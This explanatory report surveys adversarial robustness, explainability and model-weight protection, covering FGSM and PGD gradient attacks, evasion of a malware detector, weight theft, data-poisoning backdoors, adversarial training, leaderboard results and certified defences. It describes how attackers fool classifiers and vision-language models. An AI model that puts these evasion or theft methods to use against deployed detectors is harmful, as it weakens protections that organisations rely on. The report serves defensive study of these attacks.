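# Adversarially robust AI models, explainability and weight protection as security investments: what the research has achieved

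## What the three investments are meant to protect

Machine learning models now do much routine security work. They sort files into harmless and malicious, flag odd network traffic, match faces at a gate and screen what people type into chatbots. These models learn their behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, which makes them useful against threats that nobody has catalogued yet, but also fragile in ways that ordinary software is not. Three fields of research deal with that fragility. Adversarial robustness is the study of models that keep giving right answers when an opponent chooses the input. Explainability, which many researchers call interpretability, is the search for ways to show people why a model gave a particular answer. Weight protection is the effort to stop thieves from taking the file of numbers that makes up the model.

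### A detector and its weak points

A hospital's security team might run a malware detector that checks every program someone downloads. The detector measures features of the file: its length, the system functions it requests, how random its bytes look, and what readable text it contains. It then computes a single score from these features. If the score passes a threshold, the detector blocks the file and alerts an analyst.

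An attacker who writes malware also controls the file, so they can add bytes that the program never runs or paste in text from a well-known harmless product. The malware works as before, but its features have changed, and so has its score. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered or composed to make a model decide wrongly.

The analyst has only a file name and a score. If the file is an update for the software behind the infusion pumps, blocking it may halt work on a ward, but if it is ransomware, releasing it is far worse. She wants to know whether the high score comes from the file's request to encrypt the disk or from the scarcity of medical programs in the training data. Inspecting the model's internals does not help her, because they are a great many numbers, and hardly any of them means anything alone.

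Those numbers are also worth stealing. Anyone who copies the file that holds them has the whole detector and can run it on a private computer indefinitely without the hospital or the vendor noticing.

### The terms, on a toy case

The detector is a classifier, a model that puts each input into one of a fixed set of classes (here, harmless and malicious). Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, which turn features into a score. A toy detector with three features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, might have the weights 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5:

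score = 2.0·x₁ − 1.0·x₂ + 0.5·x₃

A file with the features 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4 scores 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1. The detector's threshold is 0.8, so it blocks the file.

The gradient is a list of slopes, each measuring how fast the score rises as one feature rises. In the toy case it is the weights, (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). In a deep neural network the slopes differ from one input to the next, but standard software can calculate them all together with little more computation than running the model takes. An attacker can use the gradient to lower the score by decreasing the features with a positive slope and increasing those with a negative one.

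The perturbation bound, written ε, is the largest change that the rules of a test allow the attacker to make. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most common measure in this research, the bound applies to each feature separately. With ε = 0.1, the attacker moves the file's features to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the score drops to 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.75, and the detector misses the malware. For a linear detector, the largest possible drop is ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights, here 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. That sum grows with the number of features. If a detector has 1,000 features with weights of 0.01 each, its score can drop by 1.0 at the same ε. This is partly why an alteration too faint for anyone to see can change how a model classifies a photograph with tens of thousands of pixels.

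A bound of this sort suits photographs better than programs. Someone disguising malware needs the file to still run, but it doesn't have to look the same, and he can add as many bytes as he likes. A robustness result therefore means little without its threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what he can change and what he wants to achieve. In the hospital's case, the threat model might be that the attacker knows which features the detector uses but not its weights, can add to the file but must not break it, and wants a score under 0.8.

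An attacker's knowledge of the model usually falls into one of two cases. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights, as an engineer at the vendor can. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, like a criminal who buys a licence for the product and submits files to it.

Two percentages then summarize a test. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the strongest attack that the testers tried within the bound. In an invented example, a model that correctly classifies 980 of 1,000 unaltered files, and 610 after the attack, has a clean accuracy of 98% and a robust accuracy of 61%. The 61% is an upper limit on the model's true robustness within that bound, because testers may later find a stronger attack that lowers it.

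### What a thief gains besides the model

Suppose the criminal has black-box access and the product shows him its scores. To learn the slopes, he has to change one feature at a time slightly and see how the score responds, which takes four queries for the toy detector and 1,001 for the detector with 1,000 features. In a deep network he has to repeat this after each step, because the slopes change. If the product shows only "blocked" or "allowed", he needs even more queries. When the model runs on the vendor's servers, every query passes through them, and the vendor can count the queries, slow them down, make the scores less precise or close the account.

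An attacker who has the weights doesn't need to query the detector. He can compute the model's gradients on his own machine, test a thousand disguised files overnight, and send the real detector only one that already works. Theft thus turns a black-box attacker into a white-box one and makes safeguards that monitor or limit queries useless. The vendor can retrain and replace the detector, but this only partly helps because models trained on similar data often share weaknesses.

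The three investments therefore depend on one another. If a detector held up even against people who had read its weights, a theft would deprive the vendor of a trade secret but leave the hospital about as safe as before. Otherwise, much of the detector's safety depends on keeping the weights secret. Explanations can help both attackers and defenders, because they show which features drove a score, and many methods of producing them start from the same gradient that the attacker follows. Weight protection also matters apart from robustness. A large language model is valuable and dangerous in itself, and whoever steals one can run it, and retrain it to drop its restrictions, without having to fool anything.

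### Who pays, and what they asked for

The largest early public commitment came from DARPA, the research agency of the US military. In September 2018 it announced a campaign worth more than $2 billion, which DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* says was for "new and existing programs". The campaign included work on robustness and explanation, but it also covered low-power chips, common-sense reasoning and the automation of paperwork such as security clearances, so only part of the money concerned security. DARPA wrote that the failure modes of AI were poorly understood, that small changes to an input could fool a learning system when they would never fool a person, and that opponents could corrupt the training data. It also wanted systems that could explain their actions. Its GARD programme worked on defences against adversarial inputs and its XAI programme on explanation, while IARPA, the intelligence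 agencies' counterpart to DARPA, ran TrojAI to find behaviour that someone has planted in a model.

DARPA now lists the campaign as complete. Looking back in *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, it said roughly 70% of its current programmes benefited from AI and machine learning, and it named a successor, AI Forward, focused on trustworthiness. The 70% figure measures uptake of AI in general, not whether the models had become harder to fool.

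America's AI Action Plan, the White House's July 2025 statement of AI policy, calls for a DARPA-led technology programme on AI interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. "Control" here means techniques that keep an AI system acting as its operator intends and let people correct it. DARPA would work with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most basic research in American universities outside medicine, and CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the standards agency NIST. CAISI has since changed its name, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. The change fits a presidential order that Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

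The programme, AI Forge, opened on June 1, 2026. According to DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), university teams are to do the research, using models and computing power from the large AI companies. DARPA drew up the list of problems after a January workshop with eight of those companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies.

DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's founding document, makes the case for spending public money. Military systems act in life-or-death situations, faster than a person can supervise, on old infrastructure and under strict certification rules. DARPA argues that private industry underfunds the problems this creates because solving them brings no quick commercial return. The programme would take the early risk and give companies a reason to invest later.

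DARPA's argument rests on a funding gap that it asserts without figures, and the companies that helped write the list stand to gain from research they do not have to pay for. Industry does not neglect the work entirely, since sellers of malware detection have a commercial reason to do it. CrowdStrike, one such seller, has a page titled *Adversarial AI and Machine Learning* that describes adversarial training (putting adversarial inputs into the training data, correctly labelled) as a defence that some organisations already adopt. The argument is stronger for work that no single company can profit from. Buyers cannot see how robust a product is, so a vendor that spends heavily on robustness may gain little from it, and a trustworthy public test would help its competitors as much as itself. DARPA's terms suit that kind of work because its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026),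 asks universities to share what they produce, preferably under open-source licences.

### What AI Forge set out to solve

The founding document sets fifteen challenges, five each for interpretability, control and robustness. In interpretability, DARPA says that many current methods find only correlations, such as "this feature mattered". It wants methods that identify which internal mechanism caused a decision and predict how that mechanism will behave under stress. A related challenge is to find the root cause of a failure that appeared only after a long run of interactions, without access to the system's internals. Another challenge is scale. Experts cannot explain every decision by hand, but software that writes explanations automatically may produce accounts that are fluent and false, and DARPA expects operators to trust them too much. The remaining two deal with AI agents, which plan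 and use tools over many steps, and with scientific results that human experts cannot readily check.

In its robustness challenges, DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee clean data for models trained on text from across the internet. It notes that a small, fixed number of manipulated files can be enough to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. It therefore asks for ways to limit what bad data can do, rather than ways to find all of it. It also asks for defences against opponents who probe a system repeatedly and learn from each attempt, including AI systems that send thousands of probes a second. These defences are meant to make attacks harder while keeping the system usable, not to guarantee that attacks fail. Two more challenges cover groups of agents in which an enemy has taken over some members, and models that keep learning from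 live data that an enemy may be supplying.

The fifth challenge in robustness is measurement. DARPA wants common metrics for performance under adaptive attack, meaning attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence, and wants them credible enough for an official to rely on when certifying a system. The request means that in 2026, eight years after AI Next, the agency did not regard the existing evaluations as good enough to support a decision to deploy. This does not prove that the earlier money was wasted, since the systems to be measured have changed from image classifiers to agents.

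None of the fifteen challenges is about weight theft. The proposals in the control section include cryptographic signatures and records of where a model's components came from, which would reveal tampering but would not stop someone from stealing a copy. Other research addresses theft, and its best-known yardstick is a scale of security levels from RAND, a policy research institute.

DARPA promised to revisit the challenges every six months, and by autumn 2026 it had done so. *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, from GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's website, lists a second cycle with nine challenges, down from fifteen. The new list adds a fourth heading, AI assurance, which covers checking scientific results and whether trust in a system remains justified as conditions change. Interpretability now covers only predicting failures and establishing their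 causes. Robustness covers withstanding adaptive adversaries and keeping a system secure and available through compromise and disruption. Poisoned training data and benchmarks no longer have separately titled challenges.

AI Forge's funding has lagged behind its research agenda. In its request for information, DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each of $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. The first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million, with computing costs on top, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. A defence department release that the St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted in *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* puts AI Forge at $40 million, enough for 26 projects at that cap if the money covered nothing else. In late August 2026, after applications for the first cycle had closed, GovSignals counted 129 participating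 institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. DARPA's programme page reports nearly 130 responses from universities and names no award. The research results achieved so far in these fields therefore did not come from AI Forge.

### Three questions for any defence

DARPA's agenda and the vendors' brochures both describe aims, but a defence can meet its stated aim and still be of little use to the hospital. Three questions help to judge whether a defence would be useful there.

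Each of the three investments has to be tested against an attacker who knows how it works. A defence that stops only the attacks its inventors thought of may fail as soon as someone reads the paper, and in security one has to assume that someone will. For robustness, this means testing the model with an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat the specific defence. For explainability, it means checking whether a person who knows the method can make a bad decision look reasonable. For weight protection, it means checking whether the safeguards still work when the thief knows their design or works for the company.

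A defence may lower clean accuracy if the hardened detector blocks more harmless files. It may also use more computing power, add delay, take up analysts' time or slow research by letting fewer people access the model. A defence that doubles the number of false alarms can leave a hospital less safe, because analysts who see too many of them stop checking.

It matters whether a defence is in use, because laboratory results come from fixed test sets and attackers who follow the rules. If nobody has put a method into a product after ten years, it may be too expensive or may solve a problem that customers do not have. Wide use may be the result of marketing, so it also matters who runs a defence, on what, and whether anyone outside the company has attacked it there.

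## Training classifiers on adversarial inputs

Researchers have studied adversarial inputs mostly on photographs. They usually test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers. An attacker may usually change each number by at most ε = 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps of a standard digital image, or about 3% of the full range.

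### Why small changes add up

As with the toy malware detector, the most that an attacker can take off a linear score is ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. With 3,072 values and weights of average size 0.01, this comes to

8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

If an attacker raises or lowers each value at random, most of the effects on the score cancel out. The remaining effect grows only with the square root of the number of values, so the score typically moves by 8/255 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.02. A pattern chosen to move the score moves it about fifty times as far, even though both patterns change every value by the same amount and a person would see at most a faint grain in either picture. A model can therefore handle random camera noise and still fail against an attacker.

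Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Engineers build deep networks from parts that behave almost linearly, because such parts are easier to train, and the researchers argued that the networks inherit the weakness of a linear score. Many others at the time blamed adversarial inputs on the irregular, highly curved behaviour of deep networks. Training with random noise gave little protection in the paper's experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A network trained on digits with random noise misclassified 86.2% of adversarial inputs, against 89.4% for a network trained without it. The linear account is incomplete for deep networks, since *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they are less linear along the direction of the attack than along random directions.

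### From one step to many

To attack a deep network, one follows the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The loss is low when the model gives the correct class a high probability. Goodfellow and his co-authors devised an attack, the fast gradient sign method, that takes a single step. The attacker computes the slope of the loss for every pixel value, keeps only the sign of each slope, and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

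x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct class, θ the model's weights, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the list of slopes. Against a linear model with two classes, no attack within the bound does better than this one. In a deep network the slopes change as the picture changes, so the direction that looked best at the start may be a poor one by the end.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes shorter steps and recalculates the slopes after each. On the 0–255 brightness scale, with ε = 8 and a step size of 2, it runs as follows:

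1. Shift every value by a random amount of at most 8.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than 8 from the original. A value that was 100 in the original must stay between 92 and 108, so if a step takes it to 109, the attack resets it to 108.
5. Go back to the second step, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

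Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how close PGD comes to the worst possible change. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different points, but their losses were nearly equal, and none was much worse than the rest. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This conjecture extrapolates from two small data sets and does not cover attacks that search in other ways. More steps did make the attack stronger. A CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attack classified 56.1% of pictures correctly after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

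### The training loop

Adversarial training uses the attack as a teacher. Mądry and his co-authors wrote it as one problem inside another:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The inner part, the maximum, is the attack. It looks for the change δ that raises the loss most without moving any value by more than ε. E stands for the average over the training pictures. The outer part, the minimum, is the training, which looks for weights that keep this average low even though every picture arrives in its worst form. If the true value of the expression were close to zero, almost no change within the bound could fool the model on those pictures. PGD only estimates the inner maximum, however, so a low loss under PGD is evidence of robustness and not a guarantee. (Certified training replaces the estimate with a proven upper limit.)

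The computer takes a batch of pictures, runs PGD on each one against the model's current weights, and computes the loss on the altered pictures with their correct labels. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that loss, discards the altered pictures and takes the next batch. It cannot prepare the attacks in advance, because an altered picture that fools the model now may not fool it a thousand adjustments later.

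A classifier's robustness depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. Goodfellow's team trained on an equal mix of clean and one-step adversarial inputs, which cut the error rate on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST. But Mądry and colleagues found that when ε is large, a network trained this way learns to recognise only the narrow set of images that the one-step attack produces, and has no resistance to the stronger PGD attack.

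Network size also matters. Some small networks that could learn to classify clean pictures well put every picture in the same class when trained against PGD. A robust classifier has to keep a whole box of nearby pictures on the correct side of its decision boundary, while an ordinary one only has to get the picture itself right. This takes a more complicated boundary, which requires more weights.

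Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because each step of PGD requires a run through the network and a gradient calculation, and all the steps must finish before the weights can change once. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with the customary ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Using a larger network multiplies the computation further.

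### From 44% to 74%

The public leaderboard RobustBench records what this method and its successors have achieved. It tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and its founding paper, *RobustBench*, invites outsiders to try attacks tailored to particular entries. In April 2026 its CIFAR-10 table for ε = 8/255 included these results:

| Year | Network | Extra training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
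|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | WideResNet-28-10, standard training | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | from outside CIFAR-10 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
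| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

WideResNets are a family of image networks, and the two numbers in each name give the network's depth and width. The 2018 row shows the method from Mądry's team, and the 2024 row shows the best model from Bartoldson's team. The standard network classifies almost 95% of clean images correctly, but none under attack.

The two rows for 2020 come from the same paper and use the same network design, but the version trained with extra pictures scored almost nine points higher. One reason is what *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on test pictures peaks soon after training first switches to smaller weight adjustments, then drops markedly as training continues. By then the network is memorising its training pictures and the attacks on them. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000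 training pictures, which is far too few.

Image generators can supply extra training pictures. Most are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture through a series of small corrections. The generators were trained on CIFAR-10 itself, so they add no new photographs of cats or ships, but they can produce any number of variations that the classifier has not seen. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues measured the effect by varying the mix of real and synthetic pictures while keeping the network and the length of training the same. With only real pictures, the network withstood a 40-step PGD attack on 56.9% of test pictures. With nine synthetic pictures for every real one, it withstood the attack on 73.8%, and clean accuracy rose from 77% to 94%. Leaving out the real pictures altogether lowered robust accuracy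 by only 0.2 points.

Larger networks brought smaller but steady gains. RobustBench lists three networks that one team trained in 2021 on the same 100 million synthetic images. The smallest, a PreActResNet-18, reached 58.50%, while a WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38% and a WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%.

The 2024 model was still first on the leaderboard in April 2026. An entry that had scored 75.28% under AutoAttack ranked below it because a stronger attack had cut its score to 73.10%. The leaderboard had no entries newer than 2024, so the lack of a new leader may reflect a lack of submissions. In a 2025 conference paper, Wu and colleagues report 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy with a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and learns which patches are relevant to one another. Their robust accuracy, only 1.3 points above the 2024 result, would be a record, but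 it comes from their own run of AutoAttack and does not appear on the leaderboard.

Robust accuracy is lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size but a hundred classes, the best entry on RobustBench is a 2023 model with 42.66% robust and 75.22% clean accuracy. Wu's team claims 44.07% robust accuracy. ImageNet, which has full-size photographs in a thousand classes, is closer to what a real product handles, and researchers usually test it at half the bound, ε = 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the 30 robust ImageNet models on the leaderboard average 46.69% robust and 73.12% clean accuracy.

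### How far scale can take it

Since more pictures and larger networks both helped, Bartoldson's team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tried to work out where the gains would end. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights on synthetic sets of 5 million to 100 million pictures, made by generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the results:

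loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants that the team estimated from the training runs. B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E. The formula also predicted the results for two sets of synthetic pictures that the team had left out of the fit.

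According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for the number of pictures it had learned from. So the team used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more pictures. Robust accuracy rose by a point, and with more computation they reached 73.71%.

The long-range prediction is less encouraging. Under the formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024. The best model had used somewhat more than 10²¹. The forecast therefore extrapolates the fitted curve across a roughly billionfold increase in computing, and a better training method would change the curve. It is a sound argument against simply putting more computing into current methods,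 but much weaker evidence about what is possible in principle.

To find out why there should be a ceiling below 100%, the team looked at the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had beaten their best model. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the altered pictures. Average human accuracy was about 64% on these pictures and 90.46% over the whole test set, assuming people would get the other 7,371 altered pictures right. The second figure is close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly matched their labels. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the human judges and the model agreed on the same wrong class, because the attack had made the picture look like something else, such as a different animal. Removing the invalid pictures raised the model's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

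The estimate of human performance relies on only three judges, all of whom worked on the project, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for a wider test. But the images themselves show that, at this small size, a change of 8/255 per value is sometimes enough to alter what a person sees. Part of the gap between 74% and 100% is therefore a fault in the test, though most of the gap between the model and the human judges is real.

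In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 existing vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered the test images in visible ways: shifted colours, overlaid geometric patterns, pasted-in objects, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renderings. These attacks used no gradients and set no limit ε on the size of the change. On average, the attacks' success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for models with ten times as much training data, and 13.4 points lower for models with ten times as many weights. But large models tend to have large training sets, and when the researchers separated the two effects, the benefit of data shrank to about half a point. Careful data selection seemed to matter more than quantity. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million curated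 images, while two models that were nearly as robust were trained on about 155 times as many.

That finding is consistent with the benefit of synthetic pictures on CIFAR-10, where researchers used the extra data for adversarial training. The team left testing against PGD for future work, and a model that handles blur and pasted objects well can still have zero accuracy against an attacker who has its weights.

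### Spending the computing power later

Developers can also let reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply, work longer on each answer. Zaremba and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning made these models harder to fool with text, but it helped much less with images. According to *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), adversarial images made for a different model fooled OpenAI's o1-v 46% of the time, and still 39% at the highest reasoning effort shown.

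McDonald, Bartoldson and their colleagues suspected that reasoning about an altered image can help a model only if it first perceives the image roughly correctly. They compared three related models that answer questions about images, one with no adversarial training, one with a moderate amount and one with a great deal. They used a PGD attack with ε = 16/255 to try to make each model produce a particular sentence, with and without an added instruction to ignore text in the image. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher the further the model is from producing that sentence. After 300 steps, the loss for the most robust model was 12.4 without the instruction and 21.1 with it. For the middle model, it was 7.0 without the instruction and 7.2 with it. The attack succeeded against the model without adversarial training even with the instruction. Each figure is the average of only two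 runs.

A large reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, likewise gained little from longer reasoning until the team retrained the part that processes images to resist adversarial inputs. Extra reasoning then helped substantially. Inference computing therefore looks like a supplement to adversarial training but a poor replacement for it. Relying on inference computing also changes who pays, because the cost recurs with every answer.

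### The price in clean accuracy

Adversarial training makes a model less accurate on unaltered inputs. The wide CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's team classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly after standard training, but only 87.3% after adversarial training. One reason is that faint textures often help to tell classes apart in ordinary photographs. An attacker can erase or reverse these textures within the bound, so adversarial training teaches the network to ignore them.

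Papers on robust models seldom state this loss, because they report the robust model's clean accuracy without that of a comparable standard model. Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with standard models of the same or a similar design. At the bounds given above, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the matches were approximate. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 figure falls to 14.0, while the other two hardly change. Only two robust models did better than their standard counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

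The best robust models lose less accuracy on clean images. The ten most robust entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard average 93.65% clean accuracy, though the best standard models, which have other designs and in some cases far more training data, reach 99.5%. A vision transformer from Wu's team reaches 95.76%, higher than the leaderboard's standard WideResNet. Its training took the equivalent of 10,000 passes through the training set, five times the length of the team's basic run, so the model avoided some of the accuracy loss by using more computation.

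Whether the loss of clean accuracy is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, an eight-point drop causes far more errors than the added robustness can prevent. The trade makes sense only where a single successful attack does much more harm than many ordinary mistakes.

### Changes the model has not trained on

A robust accuracy of 73.71% applies to only one kind and size of change to the input. Robust accuracy falls quickly as the changes get larger. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), small CIFAR-10 networks with ten-step adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at ε = 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. On CIFAR-100, a one-step method, which needs less computation, came within about a percentage point of ten-step training at 8/255, but its robust accuracy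 was zero at 32/255.

Protection also weakens when the attacker distributes changes across the image differently. Norms other than ℓ∞ cap the total change, so an attacker can alter a few pixels heavily and leave the rest alone. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models under several norms and recorded each model's worst result. This revealed an average gap of 23.5 points, equal to most of the field's gain on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard between 2018 and 2024.

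Results are similar for changes that no norm describes well. Zimmerli and colleagues retrained a standard image network on pictures overlaid with geometric patterns. The network then handled patterns with new shapes, sizes and angles, but not new colours. Six volunteers stayed above 93% accuracy on such pictures, even with the densest patterns. A defender who relies on adversarial training therefore has to guess in advance what kinds of change an attacker will use. For photographs, the defender can at least limit the guess to changes that leave the picture recognisable to people, but this limit doesn't help those who train malware detectors on adversarial files.

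## Proving that no small change can alter a decision

The robust accuracies on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard hold only until someone finds a stronger attack. A certificate, by contrast, is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated bound alters the model's decision on a given input, whatever method the attacker uses and however well he knows the model. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. *LiST* (2026) explains that certified accuracy is a lower limit on a model's true robust accuracy, and tested accuracy is an upper limit.

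The two limits are nearly equal for one model on RobustBench, a five-layer network from 2020. At ε = 8/255, its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its tested accuracy is 32.64%, so only 40 of the 10,000 test pictures remain in doubt. But its clean accuracy is just 44.73%.

### Following an interval through a network

The simplest way to prove a bound is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Interval bound propagation replaces each input value with the range of values the attacker can change it to, then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each neuron could take.

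A toy layer has two inputs and two neurons:

a = x₁ + x₂
b = x₁ − x₂

If the inputs are 0.6 and 0.3 and ε is 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. Neuron a then ranges from 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, and neuron b from 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 to 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Many networks next apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. It changes nothing here because both intervals are positive.

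A second layer then subtracts b from a to give the model's score, and a positive score means "cat". The lowest possible score is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and the highest is 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0. Since even the lowest score is positive, no change within the bound can alter the decision, and the picture is certified.

The interval is wider than necessary. Because a − b equals 2x₂, the true score lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The calculation reached 0.2 by combining the lowest a, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the highest b, which requires x₁ = 0.7. Interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons depending on the same x₁, and the error grows with depth. If every layer computes a sum and a difference in this way, then after four layers the computed score ranges from −0.4 to 2.6, so the method can no longer prove that the decision is safe, even though the true score stays positive, between 0.8 and 1.6.

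Developers therefore train networks to keep their intervals narrow, by calculating the loss from the worst values that the intervals allow. The interval method overestimates the worst-case loss, whereas PGD underestimates it. Training on the overestimate restricts the network's weights, which lowers clean accuracy. Tighter bounds exist, but Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that these consistently give worse results in training, apparently because they make the loss harder to minimise.

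The best current methods mix the two kinds of loss. In the version from Melis and colleagues, the new network learns partly from a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design:

loss = (1 − α) · (difference from the teacher) + α · (interval loss)

The first term compares the new network's class probabilities on an attacked picture with the teacher's on the clean one. The constant α, between 0 and 1, weights the provable part. The team claims record certified accuracy on several benchmarks, and found that copying the teacher's output scores was up to 5.4 points better than copying its internal features.

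Complete verifiers determine exactly whether any small change within a set limit can alter a network's decision. A ReLU neuron behaves linearly on either side of zero, so when its interval includes zero, the verifier can split the problem into two cases and calculate tighter bounds for each. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes this repeated splitting, known as branch and bound, which continues until the verifier has proved every case safe or found an adversarial input. Thirty undecided neurons can produce 2³⁰ cases, about a billion, so the running time can grow exponentially. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (neuron outputs), and even those networks needed a kind of training that limited what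 they could learn. Verifiers have become faster since then, but their running time is still exponential in the worst case.

### A majority vote under noise

Cohen and colleagues avoided analysing the network at all. Their method, randomised smoothing, uses Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on pictures with this noise added, so that it learns to recognise noisy pictures.
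2. Make 100 noisy copies of the new picture and classify each. The most common class becomes the candidate answer.
3. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many the classifier puts in the candidate class.
4. From that count, calculate p, a lower limit on the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy this class. The limit holds with 99.9% confidence. If p is not above one half, abstain.
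5. Otherwise, certify the answer within the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under it to the left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The radius R is measured in the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The certificate applies only to the majority vote, and the underlying classifier may still be easy to fool.

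When an attacker changes a picture by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too, and the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. The probability of the candidate class therefore cannot drop far. The researchers worked out which classifier, among all those with the same p, would lose the most from the move. It is one with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the change, and its probability drops to

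Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of the change. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it works at any size. The team also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same p would give a different answer.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and R is 1.16. The certificate then covers a change to one pixel value across its full range, or to 1,000 values by eight brightness steps each. But an attacker under the ℓ∞ norm can change every value. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by c gives an ℓ2 size of c × √150,528, or 388c. The certificate covers this only if 388c is below 1.16, which limits c to 0.0030, or about 0.8/255. The smallest change an ordinary image file can store is one brightness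 step, or 1/255, so the certificate does not rule out even an attack that changes every value by one step.

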